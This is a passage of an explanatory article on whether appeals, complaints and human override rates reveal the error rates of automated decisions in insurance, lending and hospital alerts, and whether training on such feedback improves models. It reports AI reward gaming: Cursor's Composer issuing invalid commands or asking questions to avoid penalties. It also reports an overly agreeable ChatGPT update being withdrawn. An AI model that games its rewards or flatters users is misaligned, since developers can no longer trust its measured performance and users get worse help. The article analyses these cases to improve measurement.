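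A customer also can't object to an error they don't notice. Someone who believes a wrong answer about their tax return will leave satisfied, and may thank the chatbot.

Silence would matter less if it were spread evenly, because complaints would then still point to the worst decisions. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, it was not. These are KFF's figures for 2022:

| Service | Share of denials that people appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
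|---|---|---|
| Ambulance transport (non-emergency) | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Medical equipment, such as artificial limbs | 1.5% | 63.9% |

A developer who started with the most contested decisions would choose those about ambulances, where most appeals failed. Few people appealed decisions about equipment, but most who did won. Perhaps only people with excellent cases appealed, or perhaps many others with good cases gave up.

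Among private insurers in 2024, the share of denials that people appealed ranged from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS. The public data don't show which patients appealed. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that illness, lack of money and lack of knowledge deter people from appealing. This is plausible, but testing it would require records of individual requests. Medicare began a pilot this year to collect more detailed figures and expects to require them from all plans in 2027.

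A bank could try to correct for uneven complaining. Suppose it wrongly refuses 100 tradespeople and 100 recent immigrants, and 20 of the tradespeople complain but only 5 of the immigrants do. If the bank knew those rates, it could count each tradesperson's complaint as five cases and each immigrant's as 20, and it would correctly estimate 100 wrongful refusals in each group. To learn the rates, it would have to audit a sample of refusals and find out how many wrongly refused customers stayed silent. Even then, the five immigrants who complained may have had different problems from the 95 who did not.

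Defenders of this view would reply that implied signals don't depend on a customer's willingness to complain. Someone who would never complain may still rephrase a question or phone again. This helps, but these signals also vary with people's habits, since some rephrase patiently and others leave after one bad answer.

### Complaints about correct decisions

A customer who wants a loan may complain about a refusal even if it was sound, and may be delighted with a loan they can't afford. If a developer treats complaints as errors, a model that approves everyone will appear to make few errors.

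There is evidence that chatbot users sometimes praise a model for the wrong things. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than a random selection. When they read some, they saw that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. In one of their two collections, many of the praised conversations were attempts to talk the model into harmful tasks, with users giving praise as encouragement. People also like flattery, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had become too agreeable after being trained partly on users' ratings.

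Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of responses in both collections, and they were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere. Most of the users who objected were therefore objecting to an answer they had received, so correct refusals were a smaller problem than one might expect. This is reassuring about chatbots but not about lending or insurance, where most complaints are about refusals.

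Other complaints apply only to the person who made them. One user asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. The first recipe was a fair answer, and the chatbot shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether each piece of real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It judged that only 47.9 per cent should, and a human checker agreed with 86 per cent of its decisions. The remaining feedback may still be useful to a chatbot that remembers each user's preferences.

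### Complaints about rules and service

Some complaints are caused by the company's own rules rather than by the model or the customer's taste. In the 2019 audit, one common cause of wrongful denials was that insurers applied criteria that aren't in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before approving a more advanced scan. A model that applied those criteria perfectly would have denied the same requests, so the insurer would have to change the criteria rather than retrain the model.

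The auditors found that other denials were made for lack of documents, although the records already in the file were sufficient. Most of the mistakes they found in refusals to pay for care already given happened because staff overlooked something or systems were programmed or updated incorrectly. Patients could have sent much the same complaint about any of these denials, and the auditors could tell the causes apart only by reading the files.

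An analyst can first work out what the correct decision would have been under the organisation's current rules. If the customer got a different decision, someone should check the model, its inputs and the reviewer. If the customer got that decision, the complaint is about the rule, the service or the result itself. A manager may still want to act on the complaint, but should keep it out of the model's error count.

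Complaints about delay need the same check, because a wrong decision can cause the delay. According to KFF, an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average. A patient who complained only about the wait might have been describing the effects of a wrong denial, and an analyst who filed the complaint under "slow service" would have missed the error.

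## Does the override rate track the model's error rate?

The override rate depends on the reviewers as well as the model, so a worse model can have a lower override rate. Override rates do seem to avoid a problem with appeals, which gave a poor estimate of how often American insurers were wrong because few patients appealed and those who did had unusually good cases. A reviewer sees every recommendation, not only the contested ones.

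### Why a worse model can have fewer overrides

Let e be the model's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong. Let d be the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and f the share of right recommendations that they override. Wrong recommendations make up a share e of the total, and overrides of them make up e·d. Right recommendations make up the other 1 − e, and overrides of them make up (1 − e)·f. Every override is one or the other, so the override rate r is:

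r = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Suppose the electrician's bank has two credit models, and officers have reviewed 10,000 recommendations from each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 10% | 20% |
| Share of wrong recommendations overridden (d) | 80% | 30% |
| Share of right recommendations overridden (f) | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 800 | 600 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 180 | 160 |
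| Override rate (r) | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 200 | 1,400 |

Model B is wrong twice as often as Model A, but it has the lower override rate because officers miss most of its errors. If every decision is a yes or no, so that overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it, the bank ends up with 380 wrong decisions under Model A and 1,560 under Model B.

If d and f stay fixed, the override rate rises with the error rate, by d − f points for each extra percentage point of error. That is 0.78 points for Model A and 0.28 for Model B. If officers can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones, d equals f, and the override rate stays the same however bad the model gets.

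A bank that knew d and f could work backwards to the error rate:

e = (r − f) / (d − f)

An analyst would use the same correction for an unreliable dissatisfaction detector; here the officers take the detector's place. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models, and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The bank could estimate d by seeding errors. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Suppose the override rate is 9 per cent, and tests suggest that officers override 12 per cent of wrong recommendations (d) and 8 per cent of right ones (f). The formula gives an error rate of 25 per cent. The result would be 40 per cent if f were really 7 per cent, and zero if f were 9 per cent.

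The bank also can't assume that d will stay the same when it changes the model. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, studied this with face-recognition software, which declares a match when two photographs score above a threshold set by the operator. They gave 801 untrained volunteers nine pairs of photographs of different people and three pairs of the same person. The pairs came from four commercial algorithms of comparable accuracy. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but volunteers were less likely to spot the ones that would still occur. They also did better with some algorithms than with others.

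A stricter setting therefore leaves fewer errors, but those that remain are harder for people to spot. If it halved both the number of false matches and the share that reviewers caught, correct overrides would fall by three-quarters, which would overstate the software's improvement. The volunteers never saw the software's verdict, so the experiment measured whether they could detect false matches, not whether they would defer to the software. The researchers also chose the hardest pairs at each setting, so reviewers should do better on typical false matches.

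The share of correct recommendations that reviewers override can also change while the share of errors they catch stays about the same. The reviewers in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) were language models, and they caught more than 99 per cent of errors however much detail they saw about how the work had been done. When they saw more detail, they rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct work, though some models were unaffected. If a tenth of the work were wrong, this would raise the override rate by about 19 points with no change in the number of errors.

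### Medication alerts

Hospital prescription alerts provide the best evidence from real work, because researchers have often checked patients' charts to see whether physicians were right to override them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46 to 96 per cent, and the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 per cent. The table shows some results by alert type from an outpatient study by Nanji and others and an intensive-care study by Rehr and others.

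| Setting | Alert about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Outpatients | Dosing for weak kidneys | 78.0% | 12% |
| Outpatients | The patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Outpatients | Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Intensive care | Drug allergy | About 80% | 83% |
| Intensive care | Dose | About 82% | 85% |
| Intensive care | Drug interaction | About 87% | 0% |

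Outpatient physicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often. If an appropriate override means that the alert was wrong, at least 71 per cent of allergy alerts were wrong, because physicians appropriately overrode that share (0.774 × 0.92). They appropriately overrode only 9 per cent of kidney alerts. Even if every kidney alert they accepted was also wrong, the total would be 31 per cent.

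An appropriate override does not necessarily mean the alert was wrong. The studies counted some overrides as appropriate because the physician promised to monitor the patient, and an alert that prompts monitoring may have done some good. The true share of wrong allergy alerts could therefore be lower than 71 per cent.

Experts' criteria also differ. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied kidney alerts in the same hospital system over the same three years. The override rate was again 78 per cent, but they judged 29 per cent of the overrides appropriate, rather than 12 per cent. By their criteria, up to 45 per cent of the kidney alerts could have been wrong, still well below the figure for allergies.

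Cho and colleagues also compared 25 prescribers who overrode alerts especially often with ten who did so less often. The frequent overriders rejected 95 per cent of their alerts and the others 79 per cent, but similar shares of their overrides were appropriate (28 and 32 per cent). Multiplying these rates shows that the frequent overriders rightly rejected 27 per cent of their alerts, compared with 25 per cent for the others, and wrongly rejected 68 per cent, compared with 54 per cent. If both groups received similar alerts, nearly all the extra overrides were mistakes. The samples were small, so the exact split is uncertain, but software errors probably don't explain the extra overrides.

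Some override rates are so high that they hardly vary. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9 per cent of 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023. They overrode 98.5 per cent of the alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9 per cent of the rest. When people reject almost everything, d and f are both close to 100 per cent, so the software could get much better or worse with little change in the override rate.

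Some developers still use override rates as if they were error rates. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) assumes that published override rates of 49 to 96 per cent for drug alerts "closely approximate" the rates of false alerts. It concludes that its method compares well because 25 to 66 per cent of the method's alerts were true. On Nanji's figures, the assumption would be reasonable for allergy alerts but badly wrong for kidney alerts.

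### What changes the rate when the model stays the same

The way an organisation counts overrides can change the override rate even when behaviour stays the same. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) studied an emergency department in Seoul where alerts appeared beside the order and needed no response. In an earlier study, the team had counted an override whenever the log showed that a physician left the order unchanged, and found a rate of 61.9 per cent. In the 2022 study, they also counted cases where the physician dropped the order but placed the same one again within 48 hours, and found a rate of 92.9 per cent.

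The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the hospital had changed its alert database between the studies and the new study covered only 20 alerts that physicians overrode often. A cleaner comparison is within the new sample of 382 cases, where the log showed 200 overrides but the team counted 355 after reading the records. The log can also overcount overrides, as with the blood-pressure alert that physicians dismissed before ordering the treatment elsewhere.

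Park and colleagues also judged 7.0 per cent of the alerts logged as overridden to be clinically relevant, compared with 7.7 per cent of the others. In that department, a logged override was therefore almost no evidence of whether an alert was relevant.

Making overrides harder lowers the override rate. Suppose the bank starts requiring a manager's signature for every override of Model A. Officers stop contesting doubtful cases, so f falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent, but they also let more errors through, so d falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The override rate drops from 9.8 to about 6.5 per cent, which might look like an improvement in the model. Fogliato and colleagues suspected something similar in Allegheny County, where hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to disagree with some of the tool's high scores.

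A heavy workload can raise or lower the override rate, probably because tired people choose whatever is quickest. In hospitals, dismissing an alert is usually quicker than changing the prescription, and studies cited by Park and colleagues found that physicians accepted fewer alerts as the number of alerts grew. In a coding tool, approving is quicker, and Anthropic's testers refused the planted command less often after they had answered 50 requests.

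Changes to what the screen shows can also affect the override rate. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) found in an experiment with 752 people that showing the AI's reasoning, whether brief or long, made them agree with the AI more. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when the AI's prediction looked confident. If a bank began to display its model's confidence, staff might therefore override the model less often, including when it was confident and wrong. A warning may have the opposite effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of participants who were warned later reported noticing errors, compared with 82 per cent of those who were not warned.

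People may also respond differently to the same advice when they think an AI produced it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a piece of student work that already had a score of 5 out of 10. A random half read that a colleague had given the score, and the other half read that an algorithm had. The score was always wrong, because the work deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. A checklist showed which answers were correct, so the right score was easy to work out.

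Teachers who saw the harsh score gave marks that were about 1.4 points from the right mark when they thought a colleague had given the score, and 1.6 points when they thought an algorithm had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the algorithm label increased this error by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. The label made no significant difference for the lenient score. Teachers who considered the algorithm competent were more likely to keep its harsh score, but the researchers asked about competence only after the marking, so it is unclear which influenced the other.

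The experiment measured the size of corrections, not how many teachers made one. But if loan officers behave the same way, and a model is too strict with some customers and too generous with others, they would make smaller corrections when it is too strict. An analyst who compared the two sets of corrections could then misjudge which fault was larger.

The override rate also depends on the mix of cases. Poly and colleagues' table includes a study in which physicians overrode 94 per cent of drug-interaction alerts in an emergency department and 57 per cent on general wards. Case mix may explain only part of that gap, because the settings also differ in pace and staff, but it can easily change the rate a lot. Suppose a bank's loan officers override 3 per cent of recommendations on simple loans and 20 per cent on complicated ones. If complicated loans grow from 10 to 30 per cent of the total,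 the overall rate rises from 4.7 to 8.1 per cent with the same model and the same officers. The model's average error rate has probably risen too, because complicated loans are harder to judge, but replacing the model wouldn't necessarily help. The bank should compare rates within each kind of loan.

### Targets for following the model

Managers can also set the override rate in advance by telling staff how closely to follow the model. In November 2023, Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, described how naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, did this. Its case managers assembled patients' records, ran the algorithm and could ask for more days. According to internal documents, their target was to keep nursing-home stays within 3 per cent of the algorithm's projection in 2022, and within less than 1 per cent in 2023.

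The target applied to each case manager's total, so if the algorithm projected 100 days for ten patients, those patients together could stay no more than 101. A case manager who obtained five extra days for one patient would have to cut four from the others' projected stays. Former employees told the reporters that people who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth had fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late.

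UnitedHealth said that it did not encourage staff to use a tool to deny care, and that medical directors made the decisions to refuse care using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson added that the target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to individual patients' care. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, reports that UnitedHealth has since had to give the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case some of its internal records. These may show how often staff departed from the projections.

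If staff did work to the target, patients' stays would be close to the projected lengths whether or not the projections were right. An analyst could mistake this for evidence of accuracy. Retraining on these stays would make the problem worse, because the algorithm had helped to determine them.

A minimum number of overrides would instead push reviewers to reject sound recommendations. Suppose a bank wants to show regulators that its review is meaningful, so it tells officers to override 10 per cent of recommendations. The model is wrong in 30 of every 1,000 cases, and officers catch 24 of those errors. To reach 100 overrides, they must also reject 76 sound recommendations. With the six errors they miss, that makes 82 wrong decisions, compared with 30 without any review.

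### How good the decisions can be at a given override rate

A target equal to the model's error rate would not guarantee good decisions either. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show why for yes-or-no decisions. A final decision is right if the reviewer accepts a right recommendation or overrides a wrong one. In the notation used above:

final accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e·d

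In their example, seven of ten recommendations are right and a reviewer overrides three. If the reviewer overrides the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are right. Each time the reviewer overrides a right recommendation instead, two decisions are wrong: the one the reviewer changed and a wrong one left in place. Final accuracy can therefore be 100, 80, 60 or 40 per cent with the same model and the same override rate. A reviewer who picked the three at random would average 58 per cent.

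The range of possible final accuracy is narrower for better models. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and reviewers accept 90 per cent of its recommendations, final accuracy must be between 80 and 100 per cent.

An organisation that knows its model's error rate can draw some firm conclusions from the override rate without checking individual overrides. If reviewers override less often than the model errs, they must be missing some errors. If they override more often than it errs, some overrides must be wrong, which is the reasoning behind Tasche's upper bound. If they override more than twice as often as it errs, wrong overrides must outnumber right ones, so the final decisions are worse than the model's own. For example, if the model errs in 10 per cent of cases and reviewers override it in 25 per cent, the reviewers must be doing harm overall.

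*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to test human oversight, arguing that people who never override a machine with a measured error rate above zero are not really reviewing it. This is a good way to detect review in name only, if there have been enough cases for some errors to occur. But reviewers could match the error rate exactly without catching any errors, as the ten recommendations show.

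Schoeffer and colleagues also show why the override rate is a poor measure of whether a new feature helps. They imagine two kinds of explanation for a model that is right 70 per cent of the time. Without explanations, reviewers accept half of the recommendations at random, and half of their decisions are right. Each kind of explanation raises their accuracy to 60 per cent. With the first, they accept 30 per cent of recommendations, all of them right. With the second, they accept 90 per cent, and all their overrides are mistakes. The two explanations therefore improve accuracy equally, but the first raises the override rate from 50 to 70 per cent and the second lowers it to 10 per cent.

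They then apply the framework to an experiment that Liu and others published in 2021. People followed the AI 86 to 88 per cent of the time and were right in about 61 per cent of cases. The AI alone would have been right in about 67 per cent. Overriding the same number of recommendations at random would have produced about the same accuracy, so the participants' overrides contained almost no information about which recommendations were wrong.

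### Estimating the error rate with an audit

The bank can measure the error rate directly with an audit sample. Officers overrode 980 of Model A's 10,000 recommendations and accepted 9,020. Suppose independent experts judge random samples of 200 overridden cases and 400 accepted ones. The table shows a typical result.

| | Overridden | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations in the log | 980 | 9,020 |
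| Audited | 200 | 400 |
| Model wrong in the audit | 163 | 9 |
| Share wrong | 81.5% | 2.25% |
| Estimated errors in the whole group | 799 | 203 |

The estimated total is 1,002 errors in 10,000 recommendations, or 10.0 per cent. The weighting matters because the audit deliberately oversamples overrides. Simply dividing the 172 errors by the 600 audited cases would give an error rate of 29 per cent.

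The usual 95 per cent margin of error comes from the sampling error in each group, weighted by the group's share of the log:

1.96 × √(0.098² × 0.815 × 0.185 / 200 + 0.902² × 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 400) = 0.014

The true error rate is therefore probably within about 1.4 percentage points of 10 per cent. A plain random sample of 600 cases from the whole log would have a margin of 2.4 points, and the bank would need to audit about 1,700 cases to reduce it to 1.4. Splitting the sample helps because the officers have already partly sorted the cases. Splitting would help much less where officers sort badly, as the physicians in Seoul did. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a related method for language models used as judges, in which early results determine how to divide the remaining human checks.

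The audit also gives estimates of d and f. Officers overrode about 799 of 1,002 wrong recommendations (d = 80 per cent) and about 181 of 8,998 right ones (f = 2 per cent). The estimate of d is uncertain because it depends on only nine errors among the accepted cases. The true number of missed errors could plausibly be from about 90 to 380, which would put d between 68 and 90 per cent. A bank that mainly wants to know how well its officers catch errors should audit more accepted cases.

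If the bank audited only overrides, it would find that 82 per cent were right for Model A and 79 per cent for Model B. The models would look about equally good, and Model B might look better because it had fewer overrides. The bank would know only that Model A had made between 800 and 9,820 errors. The difference between the models is almost entirely in the accepted cases. If the experts reviewed 400 accepted cases from each model, they would find about nine errors for Model A and about 61 for Model B.

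The audit also fails if the experts can see the model's answer, because it may influence theirs. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in quotations from community discussions, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. People who saw suggestions adopted many of them. When the researchers used those people's labels as the correct answers, the model's measured performance rose significantly. The suggestions didn't save time, but people who saw them generally felt more confident. Labelling themes takes interpretation, so the effect may be smaller for questions with a clear answer.

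If seeing Model A's answers caused the bank's experts to miss half of its errors, the audit would report an error rate of about 5 per cent. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the figure. The experts may also be reluctant to contradict a colleague, so the bank has to remove both the model's answer and the officer's decision from the file. The experts judge the file without waiting to see whether the loan is repaid, since the bank would learn this only for loans it had granted.

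*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project to label text in several languages, in which people see the model's answer only after recording their own. This keeps their first judgment independent but still lets them use the model's answer to find what they missed. In one case, the model linked the label "vegetarian" to an Italian remark about a dish not looking vegetarian, a connection people had overlooked. The bank could do the same, but it should keep both the first and the revised judgments and send any changes to another expert, because the heart-sound experiment showed that people sometimes give up correct answers after seeing a system's wrong one.

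Experts make mistakes even when they work blind, and their false alarms distort the estimated error rate most when real errors are rare. Suppose the experts recognise 95 per cent of wrong recommendations but also mark 2 per cent of right ones as wrong. The identity applies to them as well as to the officers, so if the true error rate were 10 per cent, the audit would report 11.3 per cent (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02). In Seoul, the reviewers agreed only moderately about whether alerts were relevant, and less about whether physicians had responded well, so they settled disagreements by discussion. The bank could have two experts judge each case separately and report how often they disagree.

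Between audits, the override rate can give a simple warning that the error rate has changed, because d and f probably won't change much from week to week if the staff, screen and rules stay the same. Suppose the override rate for Model A rises from 9.8 to 13 per cent. If d and f are unchanged, the error rate has risen to about 14 per cent. Alternatively, the model may be no worse, and officers may have started to override 5.6 per cent of correct recommendations instead of 2 per cent. A quick audit of 200 new overrides could distinguish these explanations, since about 87 per cent of the overrides would be correct if the model had got worse, and about 62 per cent if officers were overriding more correct recommendations.

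## Does training on overrides and complaints improve the model?

The electrician's bank can learn from an audit how often its model is wrong, and it might improve the model by training on the overrides and complaints in the log. Most published attempts at this come from voice assistants, coding tools and chatbots, where users react within seconds and developers can retrain quickly. Some worked well, others made little difference, and one contributed to a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew.

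### Four ways to use a logged decision

The model recommended refusing the electrician, and the officer lent her €12,000. The bank could use that row in four ways:

| Route | What the bank takes from the row | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected label | The right answer for these inputs is to lend €12,000 | The officer was right |
| Preference pair | Lending €12,000 is better than refusing | The officer's choice was better than the recommendation |
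| Reward | The recommendation to refuse loses a point | Officers accept good recommendations and reject bad ones |
| Test case | Every new version of the model must handle this application correctly | Someone has established the right answer |

Reviewers need to be most accurate when their corrections are used as labels, because the model learns to copy their decisions. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm, so their overrides would make poor labels. GitHub, whose Copilot tool suggests edits to programmers' code, points out that even training on good examples can't explicitly teach a model what makes a suggestion bad.

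A preference pair includes the bad option too. Developers often train language models on such pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which minimises this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability the model in training gives a response, π₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the original model gives it, and β sets how strongly the pair counts. As before, σ turns any number into a probability. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely than it was at the start, or the rejected one less likely. A pair can be useful even if both responses were wrong, as they would be if the bank should have lent the electrician the full €20,000.

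A reward rates an output but doesn't show a better one, so the model has to produce many different outputs before training can favour the ones that score well.

Turning a failure into a test case is the least risky way to use it, because the case never enters the training data. It can also prevent a bad repair. If retrained versions keep failing on the electrician's application, the bank has reason to add the missing field for contracts.

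### Requests that people rephrase

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes an early large-scale success with Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. A system learned from customers who repeated a failed request. For example, Alexa sometimes transcribed "play imagine dragons" as "play maj and dragons" and found no such artist. Some customers tried again until Alexa transcribed the name correctly. The system searched three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers for such sequences. When a faulty request came up again, the system replaced it with the successful one before Alexa tried to interpret it.

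The system chose replacements using a Markov chain, a model of how likely each request is to lead to another request, to success or to failure. It counted a failure if the customer interrupted Alexa or gave up after an error, and a success otherwise. Suppose that 10 per cent of "maj and dragons" requests succeed as they are, 60 per cent lead to "imagine dragons", and 90 per cent of those succeed. The chance of success through "imagine dragons" is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent, which is higher than 10 per cent, so the system would make the replacement.

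The system updated its list daily and dropped any replacement that did significantly worse than leaving the request unchanged. In live A/B tests, which give some customers the new system and others the old one, it had a win/loss ratio of 11.8 and reduced the rate of failed requests by more than 30 per cent.

Music requests suit this method unusually well because customers know which song they wanted, find out at once whether they got it, and often correct the system in their next sentence. Borrowers who are refused a loan can't give comparable feedback.

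### Accepted and rejected code

Cursor, a code editor, includes a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turned these responses into a reward in 2025. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

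0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore scores best if it makes a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent.

After this training, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30. The new model would make 79, and programmers would still accept about 30 (79 × 0.30 × 1.28). Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. This helps programmers, because unwanted suggestions are distracting, but the higher rate doesn't show that the model got better at writing code.

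The meaning of a rejection depends on how the software records it. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system that logs a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so a slow, careful reader looks dissatisfied. An acceptance can also mislead, since the programmer may delete the code a minute later. The amount of text that programmers accept and keep is harder to inflate than the acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model raised the amount of accepted and kept text by 20 per cent, and the acceptance rate by 12 per cent.

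Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it before release. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are modest. The new version also responded 10.3 per cent faster, which may have pleased users by itself.

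The training also taught Composer to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so issuing one let the model avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

In a subtler exploit, Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of editing, because part of the reward depended on its edits. Questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking, and it would have ended up editing far less. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. Similarly, if a bank rewarded its credit model for avoiding overrides, the model might recommend sending every hard case to a specialist, because officers would seldom override that recommendation.

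Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to catch with real users, who are trying to get something done and will notice if the model doesn't help. They add that this requires a reward that captures what users want, and both exploits arose because the reward didn't. Exploits also occur without user data. Cursor reports that a later model, Composer 2.5, found ways to exploit its rewards on artificial tasks graded by automatic tests.

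### Feedback found in chats

Because software detects chatbot users' reactions poorly, chats are a harder test of whether logged signals can improve a model.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) produced 20,281 preference pairs from 148,715 conversations with ChatGPT. In one version, the rejected response was one that a user had disliked, and GPT-4 wrote the preferred response after reading a summary of what the user wanted. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had a Llama model rewrite unsatisfactory responses using the user's next message, and trained the model to prefer the rewrites. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses that users had objected to, and trained two older models to copy the rewrites.

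Comparing a model trained on feedback with the original overstates the value of the feedback, because extra training or text written by a stronger model can raise scores by itself. The table therefore includes models that were trained similarly but without users' reactions.

| Study and model | Test | Original | Trained without user feedback | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, Phi 3 | AlpacaEval 2 | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 |
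| Shi and colleagues, Qwen 2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 |
| Jin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Jin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | Held-out user requests | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, Vicuna | MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Liu and colleagues, Vicuna | WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |

AlpacaEval 2 and the test on held-out requests measure the percentage of a model's answers that a judge model prefers to another model's. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests.

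Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2 came without user feedback. Adding feedback raised the score by 2.4 points for Phi 3 and half a point for Llama. Qwen did slightly better without feedback, but gained 4.3 points from it when Qwen wrote its own training responses. The benefit was larger on the held-out requests, where the judge also considered each user's past preferences. We would expect this if feedback mainly reveals what particular people like.

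Training on feedback did worst on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up below its original score. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to guess at unstated wishes, which is a disadvantage when the instructions are already clear. They also tried a simpler method that encouraged responses users had praised and discouraged those they had criticised. This also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score, to between 21 and 24 depending on the source of the conversations.

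In Jin and colleagues' study, training on feedback worked much better when a separate model first scored each rewrite and discarded those that were worse than the original. This filtering increased the gain from 2.5 to 23.4 points on the held-out requests and from 3.3 to 17.7 points on standard tests. Training on conversations from 1,268 people also worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten people.

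Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that using judge models hides the benefit of feedback. They planted errors in answers and had a judge model compare revisions made with and without feedback. When the larger model wrote the revisions, the judge preferred the one made without feedback in 38 per cent of cases and the one made with feedback in 27 per cent, although the feedback had helped to fix more errors. In another test, a model picked the corrected answer 88 per cent of the time when it could have fixed the error unaided, but 72 per cent when it needed feedback to do so.

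Judges may therefore have understated the gains on WildBench, where the problems are harder. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues only compared revised answers and did not train a model on them, so they showed that feedback contains useful information but not whether a model trained on it will do better on new requests.

The newest method doesn't sort the feedback at all. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a model often gives a better answer once it has read the user's next message. For each word of the original answer (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), they calculate:

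A = log(probability of the word given the user's next message / probability without it)

In the paper's example, a user wants a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the chatbot replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. When the complaint is added to its context, the model gives those words a lower probability, so A is negative and training makes them less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities should hardly move, and training on the message changes the model little.

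One study trained four small models on 14,000 conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The two Olmo models gained at most 1.8 points on any test. These results are encouraging for such a cheap source of data, but most of the gains are small.

### When approval becomes the goal

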